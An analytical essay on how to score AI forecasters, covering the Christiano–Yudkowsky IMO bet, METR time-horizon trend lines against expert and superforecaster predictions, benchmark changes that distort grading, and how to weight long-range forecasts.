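Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, have long disagreed about whether AI's development will be smooth or abrupt. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their views implied different predictions, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put his own probability at 8 percent and Yudkowsky's at at least 16 percent, which he later treated as exactly 16.

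AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved yes. Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so the Bayes factor in Yudkowsky's favour is 0.16/0.08, or 2. Christiano had calculated this beforehand and called it one bit of credit, since a bit is a factor of 2. If no AI had won gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

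So if an event that both men thought unlikely happens, someone who trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A series of such questions would separate them very slowly. If 16 percent were the right probability every time, most of the events would not happen, and each one that didn't would shift the odds slightly back toward the other man. On average, it would take about 130 independent questions to reach odds of 100 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

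One commenter thought that even a factor of 2 was far too large and suggested about 1.05, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that people really want to know whose model of AI is right, and that a few hours of thought about olympiad problems is an imperfect test of that. He had also warned beforehand that the result would be weak evidence about whether trends continue or progress is smooth, since there was hardly any trend in AI mathematics to extrapolate.

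He thought the result should change his views about AI more than his views about Yudkowsky. If an AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent.

Anyone who hears only that Yudkowsky was right and Christiano was wrong will misjudge both, because that leaves out how they did against other forecasters. A commenter who said 30 percent beat Yudkowsky by a factor of nearly 2. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, one trader had pushed a similar question down from 58 to 40 percent because he thought it was too high, and 40 percent beats Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of 2.5. Christiano beat the tournament's superforecasters by a factor of about 3.5, which is more than he lost by to Yudkowsky.

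### Trend lines against expert judgement

METR's time horizons allow a more direct test of experts against trend lines. In 2025 the trend was more accurate than at least one argument for faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an AI researcher posting as ryan_greenblatt (2025) described reasonably compelling reasons to expect very rapid progress that year, perhaps an 8-hour horizon at 50 percent success by August. Progress was slower than that. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but without a large jump.

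For 2026, anyone extrapolating had to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. In late November 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. We can extend several trends from there and compare them with forecasts by Ajeya Cotra:

| Forecast or rule | Horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours in late November 2026 |
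| Doubling every 135 days | 33 hours in late November 2026 |
| Ten times a year | 50 hours in late November 2026 |
| Cotra in January | 24 hours at the end of 2026 |
| Cotra in March | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 |

Cotra's January forecast was the closest in the table to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. The result was also well inside her 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Her higher forecast in March seems to have been less accurate.

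However, METR had switched to harder tasks by November. If the result is off by as much as ErnestScribbler found possible in the older data, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, which covers every row except the last. So we can't use this result to say which trend line was best, or that Cotra's judgement was better than a trend line.

The speed of growth is easier to compare. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised estimates for 2026, put growth at about ten times a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Growing tenfold in a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November. So far that growth rate has proved right, and the predicted slowdown has not come.

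Panels of experts stayed closer to the slow trend. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May that asked people to predict the longest horizon at 80 percent success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The slow trend, which doubles every seven months, also gives 3.5 hours when extended from 1.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

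If the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since then, it will be about 14 hours at the end of December. That would be four times what the experts predicted, but only about a ninth of the 120 hours that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave for a typical run at the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario. The 120-hour figure would be further off than the experts' forecast.

The same panel forecast when AI would reach a horizon of 8 hours at 80 percent success. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even at the slow rate of doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach 8 hours around September 2027. The panel was therefore predicting a slowdown, and we should soon know whether it was right.

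Epoch AI's capabilities index gives another trend line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and its slope depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. In a fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models, the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

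They also found a formula that converts capability into a METR time horizon. Extending their trend to November 2026 and applying the formula gives about 40 hours at 50 percent success, or between 26 and 64 hours using the ends of their interval. METR's 27 hours is near the bottom of that range, so the trend looks too fast by this measure, but it looks too slow on the index itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above what the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted.

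Neither measure shows that AI has progressed this fast at everything. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures but noted that they focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have deliberately trained their models. A trend line that predicts benchmark scores very well can still be a bad forecast of what AI will do in an office. Naam calculates that time horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own use of AI, and 41 times as long as those Google sees.

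### Why a coin flip is the wrong rival

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partly right predictions.

The report rejects comparing its results with a coin flip, which might make it look no better than chance. Most of its predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and it argues that predicting nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative.

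If only full hits count as having happened, someone who bet against every prediction on these 69 questions would have been right 36 times, or 52 percent, and would have beaten the report. With half credit for the partly right predictions, this person would have scored 43 percent and lost. Always betting against the predictions wins or loses by only a few points here, but it has no practical use, as was the case with Finley's tornado forecasts.

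It would be better to compare the 33 hits in 69 predictions with how often events of this kind usually happen. If they happen one time in five, random picks would have produced about 14 hits, and 33 is impressive. If they happen half the time, random picks would have produced about 35. Nobody has reported what other forecasters thought of the same predictions, so we don't know which rate is closer to the true one.

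The record does show which topics the forecasters predict better. In the editions from 2018 to 2024, predictions about the AI industry scored 75 percent with half credit, while those about geopolitics and investment scored 38 percent. Nardo found a similar pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay.

The State of AI Report says that its misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that, within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. Chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022, but the prediction still counts as a miss. Near misses matter most for the latest batch, from 2025, which had two hits, five partly right predictions and three misses. That batch scores 20 percent if partly right predictions get no credit and 45 percent if they get half credit.

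### When the measure changes before the grading

Forecasters can be compared on a question only if its meaning stays the same, and AI benchmarks often change within a year. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the period the AI Digest survey covered. The final RE-Bench score came from only five of the seven original tasks. For FrontierMath, the survey gave respondents a score of about 25 percent from OpenAI's own testing, but the final result came from Epoch AI, which had measured the same model at only 18.7 percent.

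Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how much such changes affect forecasts. One example was METR's move from version 1.0 of its time horizon test to version 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. If the new version had changed every horizon by the same percentage, growth rates would have stayed the same. But for the seven models METR measured on both versions, a doubling of the horizon on the old one corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one.

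Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2025 that horizons would grow eightfold, and on the old version of the test they did. An eightfold increase on the old version corresponds to about a 12-fold increase on the new one, so a grader using the new version would judge the forecast much too low. With only seven models, the increase on the new version could be anywhere from about 8-fold to 18-fold. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent distortion in the growth rate would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

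Even on an unchanged test, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted while AI was progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range would overstate the pace afterwards. This makes the rapid growth in 2026 more impressive, if the new tasks measure the same thing as the old ones.

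Relying on one source causes another problem. Of the 71 measurements Costa collected, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. Ten forecasters who extrapolate METR's figures may agree closely, but an error in those figures would mislead all ten. Costa recommends that a forecast state the exact benchmark version, the model, tools and computing budget it assumes, and how graders should score it after the benchmark changes. Few of the forecasts in this section meet that standard.

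### From short-range accuracy to long-range weights

Even if we knew exactly who had forecast best over one or two years, we would still need to decide how much more to trust that person's forecasts for 2030 or 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that the field lacks both the resolved forecasts needed for calibration and independent checks of its influential models. It also found that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, so better data alone may not resolve their disagreements.

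The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether the people who did best on short-range questions shared a view of the long-range risks. If they had, that view would have gained some support, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, mostly not about AI, the tournament could easily have missed a weak relationship.

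One of its questions shows how much depends on the choice of weights. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. We can combine the two forecasts in several ways:

- If we weight the groups equally because they were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, the answer is 5 percent.
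- If we treat the four AI results as a single surprise with a Bayes factor of 3 in the experts' favour, it is 7 percent.
- If we treat those results as independent, with a factor of 65, it is almost 9 percent.

All three use the same record. The first assumes that forecasting skill is general, and the others assume that accuracy on AI benchmarks carries over to a question about general intelligence. The tournament's results so far don't show which assumption is right.

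Both groups have also changed their views since 2022. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than experts had, raised their average rating by 0.39 points from nine months earlier, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. Superforecasters now also expect AI to complete 8-hour tasks sooner than experts do. Penalizing their new forecasts for their 2022 errors could correct for the same error twice, because they have already corrected some of it themselves.

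Long-range forecasts remain far apart. In that survey, experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The milestones differ, but that does not easily explain a gap of more than 20 years. The two groups' forecasts of time horizons for the end of 2026 were also far apart, and grading them in January will at least show which group was closer on that question.
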